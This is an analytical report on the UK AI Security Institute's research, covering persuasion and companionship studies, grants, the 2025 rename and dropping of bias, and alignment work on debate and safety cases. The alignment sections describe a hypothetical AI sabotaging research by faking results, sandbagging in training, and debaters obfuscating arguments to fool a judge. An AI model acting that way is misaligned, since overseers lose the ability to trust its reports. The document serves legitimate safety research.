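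According to Gausen's summary of the results, people came to want the AI's company more over the month even as they enjoyed it less. They became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately, not to the most insistent ones. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate preferences could therefore select for behaviour that doesn't benefit them in the long run.

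The institute also surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people. A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly one in ten did so every week and 4% every day, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. The matching sample size suggests that these were the people who had signed up for the study of repeated use.

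Researchers also examined a Reddit community of more than two million users interested in AI companions. Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* reports that when the chatbots stopped working, some users described "symptoms of withdrawal" such as anxiety and poor sleep. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so their posts do not show how common this reaction is among all users.

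The human influence team continued its work in 2026. In April, the AI Security Institute published the team's work on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June, it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

### Grants for systemic safety

The institute covered a broader range of social questions through grants than through its own experiments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Donelan announced a fund of up to £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI rather than changing the models themselves. For example, a project against misinformation might work on the platforms that spread false images instead of the image generators.

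Summerfield led the programme with Shahar Avin, who joined on secondment. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* describes Avin as a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge who had previously worked at Google. Avin therefore brought experience of both industry and the AI safety community to the institute's widest programme on society.

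Labour kept the fund after the 2024 election. Kyle opened it to applications that October with a first phase worth £4 million. He presented it as a way to build public trust so that Britain could adopt AI faster, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, organised the reviews, but the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) says the institute would make the final decision. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20 to receive up to £200,000 each.

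The winners included many of the kinds of specialist missing from the institute's early staff. Gina Neff, a sociologist at Queen Mary University of London, led a project on workers' ability to deal with AI risks. Other projects studied AI in hospitals, judges' decisions and hazardous industries. Two projects concerned privacy, one on AI that can work out where a photograph was taken and the other on AI in wearable devices. The Alan Turing Institute looked at how false information could cause public disorder during a security incident.

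None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination. The projects on judges and on public services may have examined unfair treatment, which matters in both settings. Applicants were also free to propose work on bias or discrimination. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* mentions that AI might reinforce social biases in the emergency services and in transport, but does not make bias a topic in its own right.

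The institute announced the awards in April 2025, seven weeks after ministers excluded bias from its work. Applications had closed the previous November, so the exclusion cannot explain which proposals researchers submitted, though it may have affected which ones the institute chose.

The next grant scheme was more closely tied to security. In March 2025 the UK government launched a Challenge Fund for research on misuse, critical industries and control of AI systems. The societal resilience team used the fund to support outside research on its four priorities, which it listed that July in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

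- excessive reliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids;
- emotional dependence on AI, especially among young and vulnerable people;
- fraud and other crime;
- instability in financial markets.

The institute did not name the team's leader in this announcement. It said AI was already causing harm, including fraud, fake intimate images and chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm. In the research agenda, the institute had also promised to look at sectors where people meet AI without being able to control or consent to it. Hiring, where software can reject applicants, is an obvious example, but unfair treatment was not among the risks the team planned to track.

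Later that year the institute funded a study of companion apps by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The study's topics include how the apps foster emotional dependence and what they do with users' data, according to Trinity's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025). The lab's leader, Abeba Birhane, is well known for research on racist and misogynistic material in AI training data. The institute was therefore willing to fund researchers known for their work on bias, at least when they were studying one of its own priorities.

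### Psychology or security?

Summerfield's background may have had little to do with the change of subject. The founding paper, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed persuasion both as an ability that malicious users could exploit and as a societal impact, but listed bias only as a societal impact. Persuasion, unlike bias, could therefore stay on the test list as a security problem when the list was shortened.

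The researchers often described their work in terms of security. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that persuasive AI could help someone stir up unrest in a rival country. The May 2025 agenda said the team's expertise could help assess cyber attacks in which criminals trick people into giving them access, and it described deception as one of the steps leading to loss of control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) listed the institute's most serious concerns as cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

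This explains why the institute kept studying persuasion, but it explains the rest of the programme less well. Privacy, psychological effects and discrimination all appeared under the same heading in the founding paper, so the list cannot explain why the institute ran a month-long experiment on one and no comparable study of another. Emotional attachment to a chatbot can be a security risk if somebody exploits it, but Kirk's experiment mainly measured users' feelings and wellbeing. The institute also acknowledged, when it published the persuasion study, that there was little evidence of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

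The dates are also evidence against ministerial direction as the main cause. The survey of voters took place in July 2024, the survey on human-like chatbots was out by September, and the persuasion experiments began on 4 December, all before ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and gave it a narrower identity. Donelan had not publicly specified which societal harms to test for.

This programme did not come from the AI safety community either. Gausen told an audience of alignment researchers that human influence was "somewhat under-discussed and under-researched" in their field, and spent part of her talk arguing that it mattered. Staff backgrounds therefore explain the programme better if "background" means scientific discipline rather than membership of that community. Summerfield and his colleagues knew how to run large experiments on people, and they asked questions they could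 answer that way.

The team could have used its methods to study discrimination, by having people from different backgrounds ask a chatbot for the same advice and comparing the answers, much as the taskforce had done with fictional teenagers. It did take an interest in differences between groups, since one aim of the deception game was to find out whether some people were easier to deceive than others. But that aim concerned which users are vulnerable rather than which users the system treats worse.

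Summerfield has been at the institute throughout this period, so there is no later period without him for comparison. Hogarth may also have appointed him to do research that was already planned. Summerfield's background better explains how the institute studied the question, and why the research spread from politics to advice and companionship, than why the institute first decided to ask it.

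## February 2025: ministers rename the institute and exclude bias

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute had published no new test for bias in the previous year, so ministers were mostly formalising an existing gap in its work. They also gave the institute a new subject, the use of AI in crime. In July it was still advertising for someone to lead that work.

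### What ministers announced

Kyle and his department explained the change four times in ten days, in slightly different terms. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle used the present tense in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" because they were scientists, not politicians. On 24 February he told Parliament, in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias".

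Kyle seems to have meant his statement both as a description of current work and as an instruction for the future. A description alone would have left researchers free to take up bias the following year.

His phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" also made the research sound more political than it had been. In 2023 the taskforce had measured how often a model recommended diplomacy as a career to teenagers from richer and poorer families. Deciding whether the difference was unfair took judgement, but the institute routinely made similar judgements, such as which chemistry questions were too dangerous for a model to answer.

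Kyle told Parliament and Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. The challenge was a competition for organisations developing ways to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and healthcare. When the government opened it in October 2023, it offered up to £400,000 in total, less than 1% of what the institute now receives each year. Assurance means checking that an AI system works as its supplier claims. Both are useful to an employer or a hospital choosing software, but Kyle did not suggest that either would involve testing frontier models before release, which was the institute's particular advantage.

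Kyle also told the institute to work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess scientific abilities that could have both peaceful and military uses. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. He had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised the industry in January. He said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

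### Had the focus always been security?

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start". In an interview filmed for Brooksl, Kyle said he was renaming the institute to be honest with the public about what it did, including its work on chemical, biological and radiological risks. He presented this as a first disclosure, although the institute had published its plan to test for chemical, biological and cyber misuse a year earlier.

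The best guide to the programme in January 2025 is Ilott and Leung's anniversary account, published two months earlier. They wrote that they wanted to measure whether models might help with cyber attacks, resist human control or "persuade and manipulate populations". The institute was also choosing among applications for its systemic safety grants. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, it had invited proposals on "both ongoing and anticipated AI risks", suggesting subjects such as misinformation and changes in the labour market, and had asked what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks adopt frontier AI. The table compares this programme with the one that followed.

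| Subject | January 2025 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Central to the tests | Still central, with closer defence links |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | Tests continue |
| Influence on people and society | Persuasion experiments under way, grants being assessed | Both continue, under new headings |
| Bias | No new published tests for a year | Ministers rule it out |
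| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New team with the Home Office |

Kyle was therefore right that excluding bias would make little immediate difference to the researchers' work. The word "always" was wrong, because the taskforce had presented research on bias at Bletchley and the government had promised in November 2023 that the institute would study it. Hogarth's claim is harder to assess. Security was the first priority, as he had told peers in September 2023, but it was not meant to be the only one.

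The AI Security Institute's later account also differs from Kyle's. Reviewing its achievements in 2025, the institute wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, found that the institute had also dropped references to "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare from its public material. Human influence and societal resilience were still two of the six risk areas the institute listed in May 2025, and it spent the rest of the year studying persuasion and emotional attachment to chatbots. Rachovitsa therefore goes too far in concluding that it now focuses only on security risks and has little room to study those two subjects. The loss of the reference to unequal outcomes is more serious, since that wording was the closest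 to discrimination.

### The critics wanted different things

The best-known criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had previously committed to dealing with such risks through the AI institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He accepted that national security was an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable".

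According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud, and the authority wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of families. This is strong evidence that bias can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that AISI should have been the body to prevent it, because the software was a government's own risk model and not a frontier AI system. An independent regulator with access to the authority's records would have been better placed to find the problem.

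Birtwistle's point about the earlier commitment is harder to answer. The institute had stopped testing for bias without saying so, but its critics could still hold it to the original promise until the remit changed in February. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, also called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations". Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, worried that large internet platforms would be left to decide what data companies used to train models.

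The AI Now Institute's chief scientist, Khlaaf (2025), worried instead that superficial checks would allow unsafe systems into military use, where an enemy might extract sensitive training data from them. She did not mention bias, and she welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she wanted evaluators to be "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day, to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The department that housed AISI would therefore promote the use of one company's models while its researchers tested them for danger.

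Some organisations close to the AI safety community were uneasy as well. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American group Center for AI Policy, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It explained that "safety" covers faults in general, as in aviation, while "security" usually implies an attacker. The distinction matters for loss of control, which needs no human attacker. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes a milder response from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the institute's name could change as long as the work continued.

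If recruits from that community had arranged the renaming to suit their own priorities, its organisations would probably have been more enthusiastic. Some people outside the community also did not want a broader remit. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people adopt AI.

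Kyle said in his speech that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that his researchers were studying how it might happen. This contradicts Meyer (2025), who reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be interested in AI "running amok". Kyle repeated the warning to Onwurah, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio for which AISI had provided the secretariat. The institute also continued its alignment research under the new name. A minister who wanted only a conventional security agency would probably not have kept these subjects, so Kyle may have been relying on his researchers' advice, or he may equally have found Bengio's report convincing.

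### A new team on crime

MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the change as broadening the institute's role, which was accurate for crime. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kyle said that reports of AI-generated CSAM had quadrupled in a year, and described a fraud in which criminals imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

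The order of events suggests that ministers chose AI-enabled crime as a research subject. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the AI Security Institute was still looking for a research scientist, an engineer and someone to lead the work. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) covered the vacancies in July, five months after Kyle's speech, so the specialists hired to fill them could not have chosen the subject.

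The institute had already done some work on crime. In October 2024 its safeguards researchers and outside partners released AgentHarm, a set of tasks, some involving fraud, for measuring whether AI agents refuse harmful requests. The researchers found that leading models often complied even without a jailbreak. Still, both the connection with the Home Office and the emphasis on child abuse images look like ministers' ideas. Someone on the staff could have suggested a larger programme to them, but there is no public sign of this.

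The researchers still chose how to study the subject, and they did so much as they had studied weapons and hacking. The institute described an early test in its May 2025 research agenda. It worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crimes, some openly criminal and others that could have had innocent uses. One was for a way to embezzle money from a company without the auditors noticing. The researchers reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set, gave them to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

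The test measured how readily a model would help with a crime, but not whether it gave better advice than a would-be embezzler might find through a search engine. The institute acknowledged that it had tested only written answers to single questions. It planned uplift studies on crime, and tests of images, audio and video that criminals could use to impersonate someone.

Research on child abuse images was legally difficult because making or possessing them was illegal in every context. A company could not directly test whether its own model would produce them. In November 2025 the government introduced measures that would let it authorise a small number of organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. The AI Security Institute said in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it had helped to shape the legislation and would work with the Home Office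 on the conditions. It also published a protocol with Thorn, a child safety organisation, on how developers and the sites that host their models could prevent abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation had already found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in a month.

The work on fraud also continued, though not as a prominent separate programme. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) released a method for measuring how much text-based models could help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and filed the work under societal resilience. The examples of research areas the institute now gives include cyber misuse, alignment and human influence, but not criminal misuse. The institute seems to have absorbed much of the work on Kyle's subject into teams that staff had already built.

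### Paris, Washington and economic growth

Kyle spoke three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris ended. The summit was the successor to the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. About 60 countries and the European Union signed its main statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The Independent reports that the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle told Brooksl that Britain had agreed to all the other texts signed at the summit.

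The American vice president, Vance (2025), told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), he promised that American AI systems would be "free from ideological bias" and that his government would protect free speech. He used "bias" to mean political slant, while Birtwistle and other British critics were mainly worried about unfair treatment of groups of people.

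This may explain why Kyle's department mentioned bias and freedom of speech together. Freedom of speech had never been a heading in the institute's testing plans, so there was no obvious programme to exclude. Ruling it out would have made more sense as reassurance to an American government that associated AI safety with censorship. Britain also had a practical reason to reassure Washington, because most of the companies that gave AISI access to their models were American. Meyer concluded that Britain was "falling into lockstep" with President Trump.

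The evidence for this is circumstantial. Kyle did not give it as a reason, and it is not publicly known when he chose the new name. He told Brooksl that his view of the institute came from working with it over the previous six or seven months. Britain also renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did. The British government could still have been anticipating American policy, as Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) notes that a bipartisan bill to rename the American institute had advanced out of committee in 2024.

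Kyle preferred to talk about growth. A month earlier the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and he argued in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. Michelle Donelan had said much the same when she launched the taskforce in 2023. This argument supports testing for bias as much as testing for security risks. Birtwistle made this point when he warned that neglecting bias could turn public opinion against AI. Kyle's interest in growth therefore explains his optimistic tone and the agreement with Anthropic better than his decision to exclude bias.

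Summit commitments explain even less. Britain had not signed the main Paris statement, and in their Seoul statement ministers did not ask governments to stop studying bias or start studying fraud. Kyle most likely acted in February because of his own government's politics, though American pressure may have contributed.

### The American institute

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of its senior staff had similar backgrounds to their British colleagues. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organisation that METR later separated from. But the director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy in the White House, and the leadership also included a political philosopher, Rob Reich, and a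 specialist in technology and human rights, Mark Latonero.

President Trump took office in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reports that the US institute's staff were not invited to Paris and were then among the targets of mass dismissals. The administration was dismissing employees still in their trial period, and because the institute was new, that included most of its workforce. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts across NIST at up to 500 of roughly 3,400 employees. British ministers, by contrast, kept their institute's scientists when they renamed it.

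In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and oppose unnecessary regulation of American technology abroad. The department did not list loss of control among these risks, though Kyle had said it should be avoided "at all costs".

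Much of the testing stayed the same. FedScoop judged that the centre's main role was largely unchanged. The two countries' institutes continued to work together, and NIST has since published results from cyber tests that both ran on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in those tests.

The American treatment of bias was stricter in one way and looser in another. Rachovitsa reports that NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Yet in September 2025 the centre tested Chinese models for political bias in response to Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American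 models did. The centre's researchers could evidently test for one kind of bias when politicians regarded it as a security problem.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore had also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Their institutes took a broader view of safety, and neither government followed Kyle in publicly ruling out work on bias.

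Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that deals with software and cybersecurity. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, had worked on language technology at IBM and on data at the insurer Sompo Japan. In September 2024 the institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems that recommended checking for "fairness and inclusion" and privacy as well as misuse and security. The guide was advice for companies developing or supplying AI, so it does not show how much the institute itself tested for bias.

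Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was already researching privacy and other ways of making technology trustworthy. Its director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a computer security specialist. The country's most relevant work on bias came from its media and technology regulator, which in late 2024 asked people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models, in English and in their own languages. It published the results in February 2025, the month Kyle excluded bias from the British institute's work. The regulator's partner was Humane Intelligence, the non-profit run by Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had once announced as a research director of the British institute.

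Both countries had practical reasons to study such problems. Companies develop most frontier models in English and for Western customers, so Asian governments want to know how well the models work in their languages and cultures. The British institute had earlier and better access to unreleased American models, so it was more natural for it to specialise in testing for dangerous capabilities. These differences could have led to different programmes even if the ministers and staff had been similar.

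Other members of the network openly disagreed with Britain and the United States. Rachovitsa reports that they rejected a proposal from the two countries to change the network's name as well. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States then stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, but Britain helped to lead them.

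### How much the comparison can explain

The comparison most weakens the explanation based on summit commitments. All four governments had signed the same declaration in Seoul, but they treated bias differently, and two renamed their institutes. The summit texts may still explain why the institutes existed and shared tests, but they left much for each government to decide.

The influence of ministers is much harder to separate from that of staff. Japan and Singapore differed from Britain in both, but also in their access to models and the kind of organisation that housed the institute. Even if every British recruit had come from a company like IBM, the government might still have chosen national security as the institute's priority. Who led an institute is also weak evidence of who did its research.

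The American case is more useful because the president changed while some of the staff remained. The new administration quickly changed the institute's name, its stated purpose and the words its partners could use. However, it also threatened the workforce, and the director left, so either the politicians' instructions or the loss of staff could explain a later change in the research.

A better comparison is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, which had a different staff and a broader programme that included health and the environment. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that Kyle also directed the Turing to concentrate on defence in 2025. He therefore pushed two very different groups of researchers towards security in the same year, as we would expect if ministers were setting the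 priorities. This was a substantial change to the Turing's programme, whereas at AISI Hogarth and his colleagues had already dropped bias from the test list a year earlier, under another government.

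## 2024 to 2026: alignment research grows under Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute in April 2024, when its researchers spent most of their time testing models. By early 2026 the institute had an alignment team, a research agenda that drew on a method Irving had proposed in 2018, and a £27 million grant fund. No other part of the programme draws so heavily on one recruit's earlier work, although a government adviser had suggested funding alignment research before the institute existed. Irving left with several colleagues in June 2026 to start a non-profit.

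### Irving's reasons for joining

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he worked on computational physics and geometry at several companies, including Pixar, before moving into AI. At Google Brain he co-led a team that used neural networks to prove theorems, and he then led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He had therefore worked at companies whose models the institute tests, and with the kind of mathematics its alignment team later used.

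In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies to coordinate instead of racing. Very few senior researchers worked close to policy, so he expected to achieve more there than in a company. He also had a personal reason, which was that safety research inside a company speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He thought this trade-off was often justified but had found it "uneasy to live in day to day".

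The same essay contains the best evidence that Irving chose his own subject. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if other people were already handling evaluations. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. Irving was trying to attract other recruits, so he had reason to stress the freedom on offer, but a manager who already had a minister's instructions for the post would probably have answered differently.

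### How debate works

Companies train language models partly by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for the ones they prefer. This breaks down when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, as may happen with a very long computer program or original scientific research. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a second AI system to point out the first one's mistakes. All three were then at OpenAI. Christiano later joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

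In their game, two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's errors.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check how long a passport takes, and can ignore the weather, the beaches and any other differences between the two places.

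Debate can also reduce a large calculation to one small check. Suppose a dishonest system claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require it to give separate totals for the numbers below and above 500. The true totals are 95 and 73, so to reach 169 it must give a false figure for at least one half. Its opponent picks a false half, the system has to split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

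In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can supervise. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a computer that can do only fairly quick calculations. If it checks one system's answers, it can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, like a completed sudoku. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can handle the class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in long board games. In their one, much more modest experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture showed by revealing a few pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate.

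### Lies that are too complicated to refute

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a particular setting. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, drew on debates between people to describe a way the claim can fail, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one.

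A dishonest system could claim that 8,633, which is 89 × 97, is prime. It could then divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent would soon find 89 because the number is so small. If the number had hundreds of digits, a standard test could still show quickly that it wasn't prime, but there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. Both systems could establish that one of the ten claims was false, but not which one. The opponent would have to choose one to challenge, and would choose wrongly nine times out of ten in the first round alone.

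*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving co-wrote at Google DeepMind, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge and the debaters can ignore most of the argument. At the institute, Irving worked on a solution that keeps this advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two systems different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, as before. The estimator only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability that it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

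In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it picks a range and claims that 90% is too low. Suppose somebody could then check the range. Nine times out of ten it would contain no factor, and the prover would gain 0.1 points (1 − 0.9). One time in ten it would contain the factor, and the prover would lose 0.9 points. The prover's average gain would be zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9), so it would no longer benefit from the trick.

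Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do this in general with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as the prover splits each claim into only a few parts. One term in their formula for this effort is 64 when each claim is split into two parts and about a billion when it is split into ten.

The repair also defeats some true arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

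Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can mean that one of them is certainly wrong. An estimator can defeat such a proof by expressing slight doubt about every step. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but a method that often rejected true claims would be of little use to a company.

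The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors, at Berkeley and the University of Texas, found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The theorem still concerns an idealised game, and nobody has proved that training a real neural network would lead it to play the game well.

### Arguments that a system is safe

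In 2024 Irving spent most of his time on safety cases, which AISI defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Engineers had long written them for other dangerous technologies, and the institute's researchers were not the first to propose them for advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework in March, the month before Irving started. David Krueger, the alignment researcher who had just left the institute, co-wrote it.

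The argument that a system is safe has to change as AI becomes more capable. A developer can argue that a weak system is unable to cause serious harm. For a stronger system, the developer has to show that supervision and other controls would stop it. If a system could get past those controls, the developer needs evidence that it would not try to cause harm.

Institute researchers worked through these arguments in roughly that order. They first published a template for arguing that a system is incapable of harm. The AI Security Institute described it as a proof of concept because a full safety case would also have to consider matters such as a company's safety culture. A sketch based on controls came next. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) followed in May 2025 and was the first detailed sketch of the third kind of argument. Irving was one of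 its four authors.

They imagine an AI company that uses a system slightly more capable than people to do its AI research. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. One copy of it answers questions but cannot run programs. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps doing one or two weeks' worth of human research in 12 hours, and the company then resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

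- training has made the system good at the debate game;
- a system that is good at the game gives mostly honest answers;
- the system stays honest in use, because the company keeps training it;
- a small number of dishonest answers could not do unacceptable damage in this setting.

The first claim fails if the system deliberately avoids certain winning strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues had some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. The second claim depends on the repair to debate and on human judges being right often enough. In earlier experiments, debate had helped judges who had less information than the debaters, but not judges who had the same information. This matters because the people supervising a very capable system may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to understand them. Buhl and colleagues concluded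 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind, and hoped the sketch would show researchers what was missing.

Critics with a background in safety engineering think the institute adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers tend to use safety cases to justify a system after they have built it, whereas engineers use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because the sketch covers both training and everyday use. But Buhl and colleagues chose one hazard, sabotage, at the outset, and a company would still have to look for others.

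Safety cases also had a practical use for the institute. After the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage the worst risks. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues argued in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that safety cases could help companies carry out these plans. The summit commitments therefore created some demand for this work, though Irving had started the month before.

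### A new team and its agenda

In its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute included alignment and control among the technical solutions it would develop, according to a summary by the trade association techUK (2025). The agenda's section on alignment was based on the debate sketch. The institute said it was interested in solutions because AI capabilities were improving faster than the means of protecting people from them.

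The alignment team posted its own, more detailed agenda the next day. According to AISI, the team planned to write safety case sketches, use them to find gaps in existing methods, and turn those gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science. A mathematician could then work on one of these problems without first becoming an expert on AI safety. The team started from the view that no known technical method was reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence.

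In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau described AISI's alignment team as a new team that both wrote safety cases and paid for outside research. Irving led the research, according to an AISI job advertisement that closed in June 2025. Pfau also had a post at New York University, and Marie Buhl had one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how to manage advanced AI. Benjamin Hilton had written a guide to preventing an AI-related catastrophe for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Most of the known authors had links to universities or the AI safety community, while Irving had come from AI companies.

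### The Alignment Project

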